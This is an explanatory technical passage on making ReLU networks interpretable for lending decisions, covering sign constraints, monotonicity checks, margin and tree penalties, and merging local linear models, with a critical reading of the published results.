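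A reviewer could read all 35 formulas, and they are not interchangeable. The largest local model has a mean squared error of 0.0005 in its own region and 0.0309 on the whole training set, about sixty times as much. PiML's example doesn't include a network trained without the penalty, so we can't tell from it how much the penalty shortened the list.

### OpenBox with sparse and non-negative weights

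Chu and colleagues did make that comparison, although they combined sparsity with a second constraint, that the weights be non-negative. They trained each network twice, with and without these constraints. One data set had 20,000 simulated points in the plane. The other two were the pairs of clothing classes, each with 8,000 training and 6,000 test images.

| Data set | Neurons in the hidden layers | Occupied regions, free weights | Occupied regions, constrained weights |
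|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | 4, 16, 2 | 266 | 41 |
| Boots and bags | 8, 2 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 8, 2 | 23 | 18 |

Constraining the weights lowered test accuracy on coats and pullovers from 86.8% to 86.7%. On boots and bags, the constrained network still classified 99.9% of the test images correctly. The free network's coefficients for coats and pullovers were cluttered, but in the constrained network's coefficients the researchers could make out the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. They judged this by inspecting the pictures themselves and did not test it with other readers.

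The constrained networks were nearly linear on the training data. For boots and bags, one region contained 7,988 of the 8,000 images, and the other two contained nine boots and three bags. For coats and pullovers, the largest region contained 7,874 images, or 98.4%, and its formula classified 89.4% of them correctly. Chu and colleagues liken this to a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which the network puts a few difficult images in other regions so that a linear classifier can separate the rest.

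Setting aside the 126 images outside the formula's region explains very little of the difference. Even if the formula had misclassified all of them, it would have been right for 88.0% of the whole training set, compared with 84.7% for the team's ordinary logistic regression. Both are linear classifiers, so a better-fitted logistic regression could have done at least as well as the formula. The network's lead over logistic regression on the test images is therefore probably due in part to a weak baseline.

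Non-negative weights barely reduced the network's accuracy, but they made the logistic regressions much less accurate. With sparse and non-negative weights, logistic regression classified 69.8% of the coats and pullovers correctly, or 79.1% when the team swapped the labels, compared with 83.9% without constraints. The network avoided this loss because it has a separate output for each class. Each output's coefficients are non-negative, but the predicted probability depends on the difference between the two scores. If a bright pixel adds 0.2 to the coat score and 0.5 to the pullover score, it lowers the predicted probability of a coat. The constraints therefore made each class's coefficients easier to read without forcing the probability to rise with every pixel.

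Chu and colleagues never tested the two constraints separately, so their results don't show how much sparsity reduced the number of regions. On images, the fixed signs may have caused much of the reduction. Pixel values are never negative, so a first-layer neuron with non-negative weights and a positive bias is active for every possible image and creates no border between regions.

### Non-negative weights make a network increasing and convex

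Another reason for lenders to care about signs is that an extra missed payment should never lower an applicant's predicted risk. Non-negative weights can guarantee that it doesn't. If one input rises and the others stay the same, no weighted sum in the first layer can fall. A larger input to ReLU never gives a smaller output, so none of the first layer's outputs fall either, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. For a feature such as income, which should lower the risk, the modeller reverses the sign of the input before training. According to *DIM* (2025), the idea goes back at least to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang on networks with one hidden layer.

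Several methods keep the weights non-negative during training. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) trains unconstrained numbers and uses their squares as weights. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) resets negative weights to zero, or to small random numbers, after each training step.

In a ReLU network, however, this constraint also makes the function convex, so it can bend upwards but never downwards. A weighted sum of convex functions is convex if the weights are non-negative, and max(0, z) is convex if z is, so convexity passes from layer to layer. Convexity also shows in the local linear models, because rising inputs can switch neurons on but not off. Each coefficient is a sum of non-negative path products, so it can only grow as more paths open.

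A lender would find this restrictive. A third missed payment would have to add at least as much to the score as the second, so the network couldn't represent a score that rises steeply after the first missed payment and then levels off. The third missed payment would also have to add at least as much for an applicant with a large card balance as for an otherwise identical one with a small balance. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) notes that a network of this kind may approximate some increasing functions arbitrarily poorly. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) finds that non-negative weights severely limit ReLU networks.

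The score stays convex even when the constraint applies to only a few features. To make the score increase with missed payments while leaving the other inputs unconstrained, a modeller can require non-negative first-layer weights for that input and non-negative weights in all later layers. The score may then fall as income rises, but it is still convex in every input because the later layers can't produce a downward bend.

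Non-negative weights reduce one source of regions, because the folding described in the previous section requires a negative weight, such as the −4 in t(x). Along any line on which no input decreases, each neuron in a non-negative network switches at most once. A network with 160 neurons therefore has at most 161 pieces along such a line, while an unconstrained network with four layers of 40 can have up to 2.83 million. With many inputs, the total number of regions can still be large, because the first-layer borders can cross one another.

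### Increasing functions that level off

The function min(x, 1) rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. A ReLU network can compute it as 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Both weights along the path are −1, so their product is +1 and the function never falls. A network with negative weights can therefore still be non-decreasing, and negative weights in the right places let its slope decrease as x grows.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, develop this idea with a reflected ReLU, −max(0, −z), which leaves negative values unchanged and turns positive values into zero. ReLU bends upwards and its reflection bends downwards, but both are increasing. They prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can fit any finite set of points from an increasing function if its layers alternate between the two activations. They also show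 that ordinary ReLU between two layers of non-positive weights is equivalent to reflected ReLU between two layers of non-negative weights. Four layers of non-positive weights with ordinary ReLU can therefore approximate any increasing function, although non-negative weights with ordinary ReLU produce only convex ones.

Such networks can be hard to train. If the biases start at zero and all the inputs are positive, non-positive weights make every unit in the first layer output zero, and the gradient is zero. Sartor and colleagues avoid this by letting the sign of each weight determine the activation function. A positive weight multiplies max(0, z), and a negative weight multiplies max(0, −z). Both products rise with z, so the network is increasing whatever signs the weights have. It is still piecewise linear, so a modeller can unwrap it in the usual way.

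On a loan default data set, Sartor and colleagues compared nine methods that guarantee the prediction moves in the right direction with 5 of the 28 features. Test accuracies ranged only from 63.7% to 65.4%. One method, a non-negative network with sigmoids, can curve both upward and downward but has no exact local linear models. It reached 65.2%. The team's own method, which can be unwrapped into such models, reached 65.4%, so a lender would have lost no accuracy by choosing it.

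Min-max networks produce downward bends without reflection. They divide a set of linear functions with non-negative weights into groups, take the minimum within each group, and return the maximum of these minimums. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces the design to Sill (1997) and notes that a recent smooth version solved a training problem in the original. The original is especially easy to read because each local linear model is one of the linear functions in the set, so its coefficients need no matrix multiplication. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reverses the order. Each branch takes the maximum of a set of linear functions and passes it through a further increasing network, and the output is the minimum across branches.

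Other designs are not locally linear. One learns a positive function and integrates it, which always gives an increasing result. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) places a learned increasing curve on each connection of the network. A reader can inspect every curve, but the model no longer provides a short linear formula for each applicant.

### Checking the signs after training

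A modeller may prefer to train the network freely and check the signs of its coefficients afterwards. If the coefficient of x₂ is zero or positive in every region, the output never falls as x₂ rises and the other inputs stay fixed. This is because the input moves along a straight line through a finite number of regions. Within each region, the output changes by the coefficient times the distance travelled, which is never negative, and the output doesn't jump at the borders. If the coefficient is negative in any region, the output falls there as x₂ rises.

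The proof fails for the unwrapped list, where Sudjianto and colleagues and the PiML guide apply this rule, because the line may cross a region that isn't on the list. Suppose the training data for the worked network were (2, 1), (3, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 4). The coefficients of x₂ on the list would be 3 and 4, so by the rule the prediction should always rise with x₂. But the output falls from 1.5 at (1, −0.5) to 0.9 at (1, −0.2). Both points lie in the region with the formula 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.5, which contains no training example. A number of missed payments can't be negative, but negative inputs are common once the software has standardised the data.

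An unlisted region can also lie between two real applicants, so even if they differ only in their missed payments, the rule doesn't guarantee that the one with more gets the higher score. Sudjianto and Zhang are more cautious in their star ratings of sparse ReLU networks. They give monotonicity three stars out of four locally but two globally, which on their scale means a modeller can impose it only roughly.

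If the weights along every path from x₂ to the output have a non-negative product, the coefficient of x₂ can't be negative in any region. This test is quick to calculate but often too strict. In the worked network, the path products for x₂ are −2, 1, 2 and 2, so the test fails, even though the coefficient is negative in only one of the nine regions, which lies entirely below x₂ = 0. If x₂ can't be negative in practice, a modeller could use a program such as AffineLens to list all the regions in a box of realistic inputs and confirm that the network is increasing in x₂ there.

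For larger networks, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* describes a 2020 method that certifies a trained network by mixed-integer programming. The method represents each neuron's state with a 0-or-1 variable and searches the possible combinations. The running time typically grows exponentially with the number of these variables, but a stable neuron doesn't need one. An L1 penalty can therefore speed up the check as well as shorten the list of formulas. The 2025 paper by Plate and colleagues cites earlier work in which penalties during training, including L1, significantly sped up verification.

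A less demanding alternative is to add a penalty to the loss whenever the gradient has the wrong sign at a training example. Sartor and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee the correct sign away from the training data. In a ReLU network, the penalty acts on every linear region that contains a training example but has no direct effect on the others.

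## Penalising unstable or unreadable explanations

Even a network with few regions can have a border close to a real applicant's data. In the example network, the coefficients jump from (5, 3) to (4, 4) at the line x₁ = x₂, although the prediction hardly changes there. An applicant near that line who corrected a small error in her file could therefore get different reasons for the same refusal.

An L1 penalty on the weights affects the explanations only indirectly, by removing some of the borders between linear regions. Other penalties add a term to the loss that measures where the borders are or how complicated the network's decisions are.

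### The distance to the nearest border

The distance from an input to a neuron's border is |z| divided by the length of z's gradient, which is the square root of the sum of z's squared coefficients on the original inputs. The smallest of these distances over all hidden neurons is the margin:

margin = min |z| / ‖∇z‖

At (2, 1) the four neurons of the worked network give:

| Neuron | In terms of the inputs | Value | Length of gradient | Distance |
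|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| z₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| u₁ | 2x₁ − 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| u₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 | 3 | 3.16 | 0.95 |

The margin is 0.71, so any shorter move, in any direction, keeps the formula 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 5.5. The border of z₂ doesn't touch this region, because another border always comes first, so including it never changes the minimum.

Two teams derived this formula at about the same time, for different purposes. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) also gives it for other measures of distance. If every input may be off by up to the same amount, the divisor is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the margin at (2, 1) is 0.5. In the worst case, x₁ falls to 1.5 and x₂ rises to 1.5, which puts the point on the border. This version is more natural for an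 application form that may contain a small error in every field.

### Training for larger margins

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, train networks to have larger margins to keep the coefficients stable. Stable coefficients don't guarantee stable predictions, because a coefficient can be the same throughout a wide region and still be so large that a tiny change in the input changes the prediction a lot.

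The obvious objective is the ordinary loss minus λ times the margin of each training example. It is hard to optimise, because only the nearest border of each example affects it and because dividing by the gradient's length makes it very uneven. The team's solution resembles the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training points. Scaling up a neuron's incoming weights and bias leaves its border, and so the distance, unchanged. One can therefore require |z| to be at least 1 for every example, and then a short gradient guarantees a large distance. The final penalty for one example is the average, over the hidden neurons, of

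‖∇z‖² + C × max(0, 1 − |z|)

The first term shortens the gradients. The second adds a penalty when a neuron's weighted sum is less than 1 away from zero, and C sets how strong this penalty is. The team also tried averaging over only the worst few per cent of neurons, but the results then depended more on the exact settings.

At (2, 1) every |z| is at least 1, so only the first term counts. The squared lengths are 2, 2, 4 and 10, averaging 4.5. More than half of the total comes from u₂, although the nearest border belongs to z₁. If we rescaled each neuron so that its sum at (2, 1) was 1, the squared lengths would be 2, 0.5, 1 and 1.1, and z₁ would contribute most, as the neuron with the nearest border should. The penalty is therefore only a rough approximation of the margin.

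At a border between linear regions, the coefficients jump by a multiple of the switching neuron's gradient. Shortening the gradients therefore has the useful side effect of making these jumps smaller, unless the weights in later layers grow to compensate.

The penalty needs the gradient of every hidden neuron, which is slow to compute by the usual method. Lee and colleagues instead freeze the activation pattern, feed in an input of all zeros and one further input per feature, and calculate all the gradients from the differences in the neurons' values. On the MNIST digits, a training step with the usual method took about 240 times as long as a step without the penalty. The new method reduced this to about 21 times, and sampling three features per step reduced it to 2.3 times, with comparable accuracy and margins.

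For their main MNIST test, the team trained a four-layer fully connected network with and without the penalty and measured the margins on 10,000 test images:

| Training | Test accuracy | Median margin | Regions occupied by the 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| Penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| Penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median margin grew about 15-fold with no visible loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. Yet the list of formulas barely got shorter. With C = 0.25, at most 28 of the 10,000 images shared a region with another image. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even a margin of 0.03 equals a change of only about 8 of the 256 grey levels in a single pixel, and two people's handwriting differs by far more than that. The penalty makes each explanation hold for slightly altered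 versions of the same image, but a reviewer would still face thousands of explanations.

With C = 1, some regions contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7. These regions are more readable than single-class regions because a reader can use their data to test whether each region's formula separates the classes.

On recordings of nine speakers, the penalty made the margins of a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step) about 4 times larger at equal accuracy and about 20 times larger with accuracy one point lower. Lee and colleagues tuned these networks on the test data, so the accuracies are probably a little too high.

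The gains were smaller for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. Each photograph has about 270,000 inputs, too many for the team to compute margins, so they searched for the change to each image, of at most 8/256 per pixel, that altered the coefficients most. For an 18-layer network, the penalty reduced the median of these worst-case alterations by 6% and the largest by 29%. Accuracy was 80.8% with the penalty and 80.7% without it. With or without the penalty, the predicted class changed for only about 40 of the 1,024 altered images, so an explanation can change a good deal while the prediction stays the same.

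Lee and colleagues tested the penalty on images and sound, so it's unclear how well it would work on credit data. Many credit features are counts, and a border between two and three missed payments is always within half a payment of a real applicant. Such a border may be a sensible threshold, but the penalty would still discourage it.

### Larger regions for provable robustness

Croce and colleagues use the margin to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. They combine the margin, d_B, with d_D, the distance at which the local linear model would change its decision.

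Suppose the example network turns an applicant down when its output is above 5. At (2, 1) the output is 7.5 and the coefficients have a length of √34, so d_D = 2.5/√34 = 0.43. This is less than the margin of 0.71, so the formula still holds where the decision changes, and d_D is exactly the size of the smallest change that would reverse the refusal. If the threshold were 0, d_D would be 1.29. The formula might not hold that far away, so we could guarantee only that no change smaller than 0.71 reverses the decision.

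The penalty for each training example is

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

where d_D is negative if the network misclassifies the example. Each term is zero once its distance reaches the target γ, so the network gains nothing by pushing borders further away than that. In practice, the team averages over several of the nearest borders and gradually reduces their number during training.

In a plot of a two-dimensional slice through three MNIST images, the regions of a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons are visibly much larger with the penalty than without it. The table gives the accuracy results for Euclidean distance. Its last two columns give the percentage of test images that the network either misclassifies or can't be proved to classify correctly under small changes.

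| Data set | Network | Test error, ordinary | Test error, penalty | Not provably correct, ordinary | Not provably correct, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1 hidden layer | 1.7% | 2.4% | 66.3% | 8.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 1 hidden layer | 9.7% | 13.3% | 91.8% | 28.0% |
| German traffic signs | 1 hidden layer | 12.2% | 14.6% | 44.7% | 34.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | convolutional | 23.3% | 40.9% | 100% | 57.1% |

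The rise in error on the photographs from 23% to 41% would be unacceptable to anyone who wanted the network mainly for its predictions. The effect on error depends a lot on the strength of the penalty, though. In further tests with the one-layer network, Croce and colleagues report errors of 1.5% on digits (1.6% for ordinary training), 11.2% on traffic signs (12.3%) and 10.2% on clothing (9.6%).

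Those gentler networks also had larger regions, but the benefit varied widely. On traffic signs, the team could compute the exact smallest change that would alter the decision for 99.97% of the test images, compared with 1.1% after ordinary training. The figure was 11% on clothing and only 0.2% on digits. The smallest change that reverses a decision is itself an explanation, so it is useful to a rejected applicant as well as a security engineer. The traffic-sign result suggests that this explanation can sometimes be computed for almost every input without losing accuracy.

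The border term strengthens the guarantees. When the team kept only the decision term, the average size of change they could prove harmless on MNIST fell from 0.69 to 0.35, although known attacks still needed changes of about the same size to succeed. Moving borders away from the data also makes more neurons stable, which speeds up the mixed-integer checks described in the previous section. For a convolutional MNIST network, checking 1,000 images took almost 2,000 minutes after ordinary training and 35 to 79 minutes with the penalty.

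### Penalising the size of a decision tree

A person may prefer a short series of yes-or-no questions to any linear formula. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) proposed training a network so that a small decision tree can closely imitate it. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) give a fuller account in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. They aim for a model that people can simulate, which means working through every step from the input to the prediction in a reasonable time.

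At any point in training, software can fit a decision tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions. Each question in the tree compares one feature with a threshold. The penalty is the tree's average path length, the average number of questions an example passes through. If 80% of applicants get a prediction after one question and 20% after three, the average is 1.4. Wu and colleagues prefer this to the total number of questions, which would heavily penalise a tree that handles most cases quickly but needs a long branch for a few unusual ones.

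Gradient descent can't use this number directly, because fitting a tree is a series of discrete choices with no gradient. The team therefore trains a second, small network to predict the path length from the main network's weights. This surrogate does have a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to make the predicted tree smaller. One training run works like this:

1. Train the main network for a number of steps, saving its weights along the way.
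2. Fit a tree for each saved set of weights and record its true average path length.
3. Retrain the surrogate on these pairs, using only recent ones, because old weights describe a network that no longer exists.
4. Continue training the main network on its ordinary loss plus λ times the surrogate's prediction.

The surrogate's task is difficult. In Wu and colleagues' first example, the main network has two inputs and hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 neurons, so the surrogate has to predict one number from about 11,400 weights and biases. To get enough training data for the surrogate, they add randomly drawn weights and weights from restarted training runs. On a speech data set, the whole procedure nearly doubled training time.

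The tree penalty was tested on 500 points separated by a parabola, with some labels flipped near the curve. When the average path through the tree was at most five questions, the tree penalty gave a higher AUC than L1 or L2 penalties of any strength. Strong L1 and L2 penalties reduced the boundary to a straight line, which fits a parabola badly.

The larger tests used recurrent networks on the hospital records of 11,786 patients with sepsis, the records of 53,236 patients with HIV, and recorded speech. On sepsis and speech, the tree penalty raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 over the other penalties at path lengths of 20 to 30. On HIV, the gain was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15. The gains are substantial, but a path of 25 questions is a lot of work to follow by hand.

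The published version, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues), claims in its abstract that tree-regularised models are easier for people to simulate than models with L1 or L2 penalties. The main evidence is path length, a measure that favours the tree penalty. The rule 5x₁ + 3x₂ > 10.5 is one line of arithmetic, but a tree that tests one feature at a time needs many splits to approximate its slanted boundary. A network with an L1 penalty may therefore score poorly for a boundary that a reader could write down in seconds.

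The human evidence consists of comments by individual doctors. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation relied on measures of breathing. He also noticed that the tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk, which led to ideas about missing variables. An HIV specialist could follow the model's logic through the trees. These comments show that doctors can use such trees to find problems. Testing whether the trees are easier to simulate would require measuring people's time and errors as they work through predictions from differently penalised models.

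A harder problem for a lender is that the tree is a separate model that only imitates the network. It agreed with the recurrent networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task. A commenter on the forum post *One way to think about ML transparency* asks how to interpret the network the rest of the time. Wu and colleagues had already argued that perfect agreement would be undesirable, because the network should be free to do something more complicated with examples that a small tree handles badly. That is a good argument for accuracy, but it means the explanation is most likely to fail on the difficult cases. A letter that took its reasons from the tree could be wrong for up to one applicant in five.

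The tree also approximates only the yes-or-no decision, so it can't explain why one approved borrower pays a higher interest rate than another. These comparisons pair the network's high AUC with the tree's short path, so the AUC doesn't measure the accuracy of the answer someone gets by working through the tree by hand. Wu and colleagues do show that ordinary decision trees trained directly on the data predict less well than their networks at the same path length.

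The penalty may make the trees more consistent when a network is retrained. On a simulated task, 10 runs with a strong penalty and different random starts produced seven trees with the same structure and three similar ones. With a weak penalty, the trees varied a lot. The simulated task had a simple true rule, so agreement may be lower on real data, though the team also reports nearly identical trees for sepsis.

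### Separate trees for separate groups

A single small tree is often too simple to cover all patients. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore fits one tree for each of several groups that an expert defines beforehand, such as surgical and cardiac patients. The paper calls these groups regions, but they are unrelated to activation patterns.

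The penalty concentrates on the groups with the longest average paths. Penalising the sum of all the paths would let the network lower the penalty by giving everyone in an easy group the same answer. Taking the maximum avoids this but isn't smooth, so the method uses sparsemax, which gives the worst few groups positive weights and the others a weight of exactly zero.

In a simulated test with five adjoining rectangles, 250 noisy training points and one group per rectangle, accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 84.5% with a single tree and 93.1% with one tree per group. The average paths were 17.9, 6.3 and 8.2 questions long, respectively. Some of the last method's gain in accuracy comes from the groups, since only that method was given the boundaries between rectangles.

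Wu and colleagues also used four public data sets, including one on bank marketing, and divided each into five groups with a clustering algorithm. The grouped trees gave the best predictions at short path lengths and agreed with the network on 88% to 91% of examples. Doctors suggested the groups for intensive care. A specialist who read nine of the trees said the groups matched how he thinks about patients and proposed a better way to divide them.

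The networks for the public data sets used leaky ReLU, so they also have exact local linear models. A lender could use the trees as an overview for reviewers and take the reasons in each letter from the local linear model. This wouldn't work for the recurrent networks in the earlier tests, because they contain sigmoids and hyperbolic tangents.

### A penalty that adds regions

Researchers who care mainly about accuracy may want more borders near the data. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, try to reduce the same distance, |z|/‖∇z‖. Their penalty is proportional to the size of the weighted sums in each layer, so it pulls every z towards zero on the training examples. It is strongest at the start of training and then fades, so that the ordinary loss can move the borders to where they help with the task.

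Under mild conditions, each additional border that crosses a small neighbourhood of an example provably creates at least one more region there. On three simulated data sets with two inputs, where regions were counted exactly, the penalty left the trained network with more regions in both architectures tested, with and without batch normalisation. It also made the loss fall faster early on and raised test accuracy for most of the training run.

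Having more regions near the data makes the explanations less readable, because each formula covers fewer applicants and more pairs of similar applicants get different coefficients. This would matter less if neighbouring formulas were nearly the same, but Wei and colleagues measured the number of regions and the distances to their borders, not how much the coefficients change from one region to the next.

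A modeller would apparently gain little accuracy in return. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, four well-known networks learned faster at first with the penalty, but their final accuracy was about the same as without it, or slightly higher. The team couldn't count linear regions in networks of that size. One of the four, a transformer with smooth activation functions, has no linear regions but still learned faster, so the early gains may have another cause.

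A smaller weighted sum z doesn't always mean a closer border, because scaling down a neuron's weights and bias also shrinks z. The argument therefore holds only if the gradients keep their length. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this, and they measured the distances on one simulated data set to confirm that the borders had moved closer. For the same reason, a modeller who wants fewer borders near the data can't simply reverse the penalty and reward large weighted sums. Doubling a neuron's weights and bias would increase the reward without moving its border. The penalty of Lee and colleagues prevents this, because larger weights also lengthen the gradients.

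## Merging local models after training

The penalties in the last two sections act during training, so a bank that already has a trained network would have to retrain it to use them. It can instead leave the network unchanged and shorten the unwrapped list by grouping neighbouring regions with similar formulas and giving each group a single formula. Sudjianto and colleagues built this into Aletheia, mainly to remove regions with only one example or one class.

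### The merging algorithm

The algorithm merges local models whose coefficients are similar and whose regions are close together:

1. Average the training examples in each occupied region. The result is the region's centre.
2. Link each region to the T regions with the nearest centres. T starts at about 1% of the number of local models and rises until the links connect every region to every other, directly or through a chain.
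3. Treat each local model as a cluster of its own. Keep joining the linked clusters with the most similar coefficients and intercepts until K clusters remain.
4. Absorb each cluster with few training examples (fewer than 30, for instance) into the nearest large one.
5. Fit a new linear or logistic regression to the training examples in each remaining cluster.

The algorithm measures similarity by the Euclidean distance between two local models' coefficients and intercepts. In the worked network, 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 5.5 is 1.41 away from 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.5 and 5.66 away from x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5. Its region borders those of both other models, but the algorithm would merge it with 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.5 sooner. Like the importance measures, these distances make sense only if the inputs are on a common scale.

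The modeller chooses K by trying values between 1 and 20. For data with many inputs, the regressions in step 5 include the L1 or L2 penalty described earlier for correlated inputs.

On the Boston housing data, merging reduced 155 local models to six. On the FICO data it reduced 7,423 to one, and the team concluded that logistic regression was sufficient there. With only one cluster, nothing of the network is left. Step 5 simply fits a penalised logistic regression to all the applicants, which a modeller could have done without training a network. Merging is still useful as a diagnosis in such a case, because it suggests that thousands of formulas were describing a nearly linear relationship. (A later section compares the accuracy before and after merging over 100 training runs.)

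### Flattening the merged models into one layer

Flattening turns K merged models into a new ReLU network with one hidden layer of K neurons:

η = c₀ + c₁ max(0, w̃₁x + b̃₁) + … + c_K max(0, w̃_K x + b̃_K)

Each neuron takes its incoming weights and bias from the coefficients and intercept of one merged model. A regression on the neurons' outputs gives the output weights c₀ to c_K, and gradient descent then fine-tunes the whole network.

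After merging, each formula applies to one segment of the data, but in the flattened network a neuron contributes wherever its formula is positive, so several formulas can add up for the same applicant. In a yes-or-no problem, a score of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%, so before fine-tuning each neuron switches on at the decision boundary of its merged model. Flattening three merged models can produce up to eight local linear models, one for each activation pattern of the three neurons.

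The original version of flattening, in Knauth's *The Self-Simplifying Machine* (2020), skips the merging. Every local model with at least one nonzero coefficient becomes a neuron. The hidden layer then stays fixed and logistic regression sets only the output weights, so there is no random starting point. The resulting network can be very wide, and Knauth prunes it by repeatedly deleting the neuron with the smallest output weight and refitting the output layer.

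In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron with a small output weight usually changes the formula little at its border, so deleting it merges pairs of similar regions. But a neuron with large incoming weights can matter even if its output weight is small. Knauth recommends deleting one neuron at a time, because many small bends in the same direction can add up to an important curve. Refitting after each deletion lets the remaining neurons reproduce part of that curve.

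Knauth tested flattening on simulated data and on classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, using 25 networks of each size. Large networks lost no accuracy. With five layers of 20 neurons, average accuracy on the digits went from 97.5% to 97.8%. With two layers of 5 neurons, it fell from 91.3% to 89.7%, perhaps because such a small network has too few formulas to build on. Knauth starts with a large network because large ones train more reliably, even when a small one could do the task.

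Knauth also applied the method to Wells Fargo's home-lending data, starting from a network with three layers of 10 neurons and 202 local models.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 75.3% | 0.8470 |
| Flattened | 201 | 76.6% | 0.8463 |
| Pruned | 17 | 76.8% | 0.8458 |
| Pruned | 3 | 76.0% | 0.8432 |
| Pruned | 2 | 75.9% | 0.8426 |

The AUC falls at every step, but only by 0.004 in total. Knauth singled out the network with 17 neurons because it had the highest test accuracy, so its accuracy on new data is probably a little lower.

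The two-neuron network has only two occupied regions, and its formulas are short enough to print in full. In the larger region, the coefficients have the expected signs. The smaller region contains only safe loans, with high credit scores, low loan-to-value ratios and no overdue payments. A higher credit score raises the predicted risk there, but Knauth explains that the network still predicts repayment for all these loans.

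The published coefficients show why the signs were reversed. The output weights work out at about 5.5 for the first neuron and −3.8 for the second, and the outputs of both neurons rise as the credit score falls. When both neurons are on, the first outweighs the second. For the safest loans the first is off, which leaves only the second's negative contribution. If two borrowers in this region differ only in credit score, the one with the better score therefore gets the higher predicted risk. This wouldn't change a yes-or-no decision, but a lender that set interest rates by predicted risk would charge the borrower with the better score more.

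### Home lending with three formulas

Sudjianto and colleagues used the smaller home-lending network described earlier, with two layers of five neurons and 62 local models. Fourteen of its regions held a single loan or loans with only one outcome. The data had 55 features, and the team sampled them so that half the loans were defaults. Merging, with a penalised logistic regression for each cluster, left three segments:

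| Borrowers | Training loans | Share in default | AUC on own segment | AUC on all training loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 5,602 | 46.0% | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Weak | 747 | 90.4% | 0.680 | 0.584 |
| Strong | 219 | 14.6% | 0.987 | 0.736 |

For the middling borrowers, who hold 85% of the loans, the credit score and the forecast loan-to-value ratio matter most. For the weak borrowers, who have low credit scores and owe a lot relative to the value of their houses, the most important feature is whether they are currently behind on their payments. For the strong borrowers, it is whether the loan dates from before or after the second quarter of 2007. Later loans perform better, which the team attributes to stricter lending standards after the financial crisis.

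The prediction horizon, or how far ahead the model looks, has opposite effects in the two smaller segments. A longer horizon lowers the predicted risk for weak borrowers and raises it for strong ones, which a single linear formula couldn't represent. Sudjianto and colleagues find this consistent with credit theory, since a weak borrower who has gone a long time without defaulting becomes less likely to default.

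In the team's comparison, merging raised the test AUC from 0.8316 to 0.8388, and flattening the three models into a network with three neurons gave 0.8368. But the text of the same paper gives the original network's test AUC as 0.8429. Sudjianto and Zhang repeat both figures in their 2021 account without explaining the difference. If the higher figure is correct, merging lowered the AUC by 0.004 instead of raising it by 0.007. Either change is small, since an AUC near 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.005 with about 6,500 test loans, roughly the size of the training set. The results suggest that three formulas did about as well as 62, but they don't show that merging improved the model.

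The lender may not need all three formulas. In the table, the formula for middling borrowers has an AUC of 0.854 on all the training loans, while the three formulas together have 0.853. That one formula therefore ranks the loans as well as all three, though the three may still give more accurate probabilities. Sudjianto and colleagues don't report the natural comparison for these data, a single logistic regression fitted to all the loans.

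The formula for strong borrowers is the least trustworthy. Its segment contains about 32 defaults, and the regression has 55 features to fit them. Its AUC is 0.987 on the loans it was fitted to, as one would expect from overfitting, even with a penalty. The team reports test results only for the three segments combined.

### What merging gives up

The merged formulas no longer match the original network. They explain the lender's decisions exactly if the lender uses them, instead of the network, to score applicants. If the lender keeps scoring with the network, reasons taken from the merged formulas are a post-hoc approximation and need the same checks as LIME's explanations.

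The merged model's predictions can also jump at the border between two regions. Neighbouring formulas in a ReLU network agree at their border, but separately fitted regressions generally don't. Suppose we merge the regions of (2, 1) and (0, 3) in the worked network and the new regression is 4.5x₁ + 3.5x₂ − 5.5. To the left of x₁ = 1, the old formula x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 still applies. At x₂ = 0.4, the prediction is almost 0.7 just to the left of this border and 0.4 just to the right. The original network predicted 0.7 on both sides.

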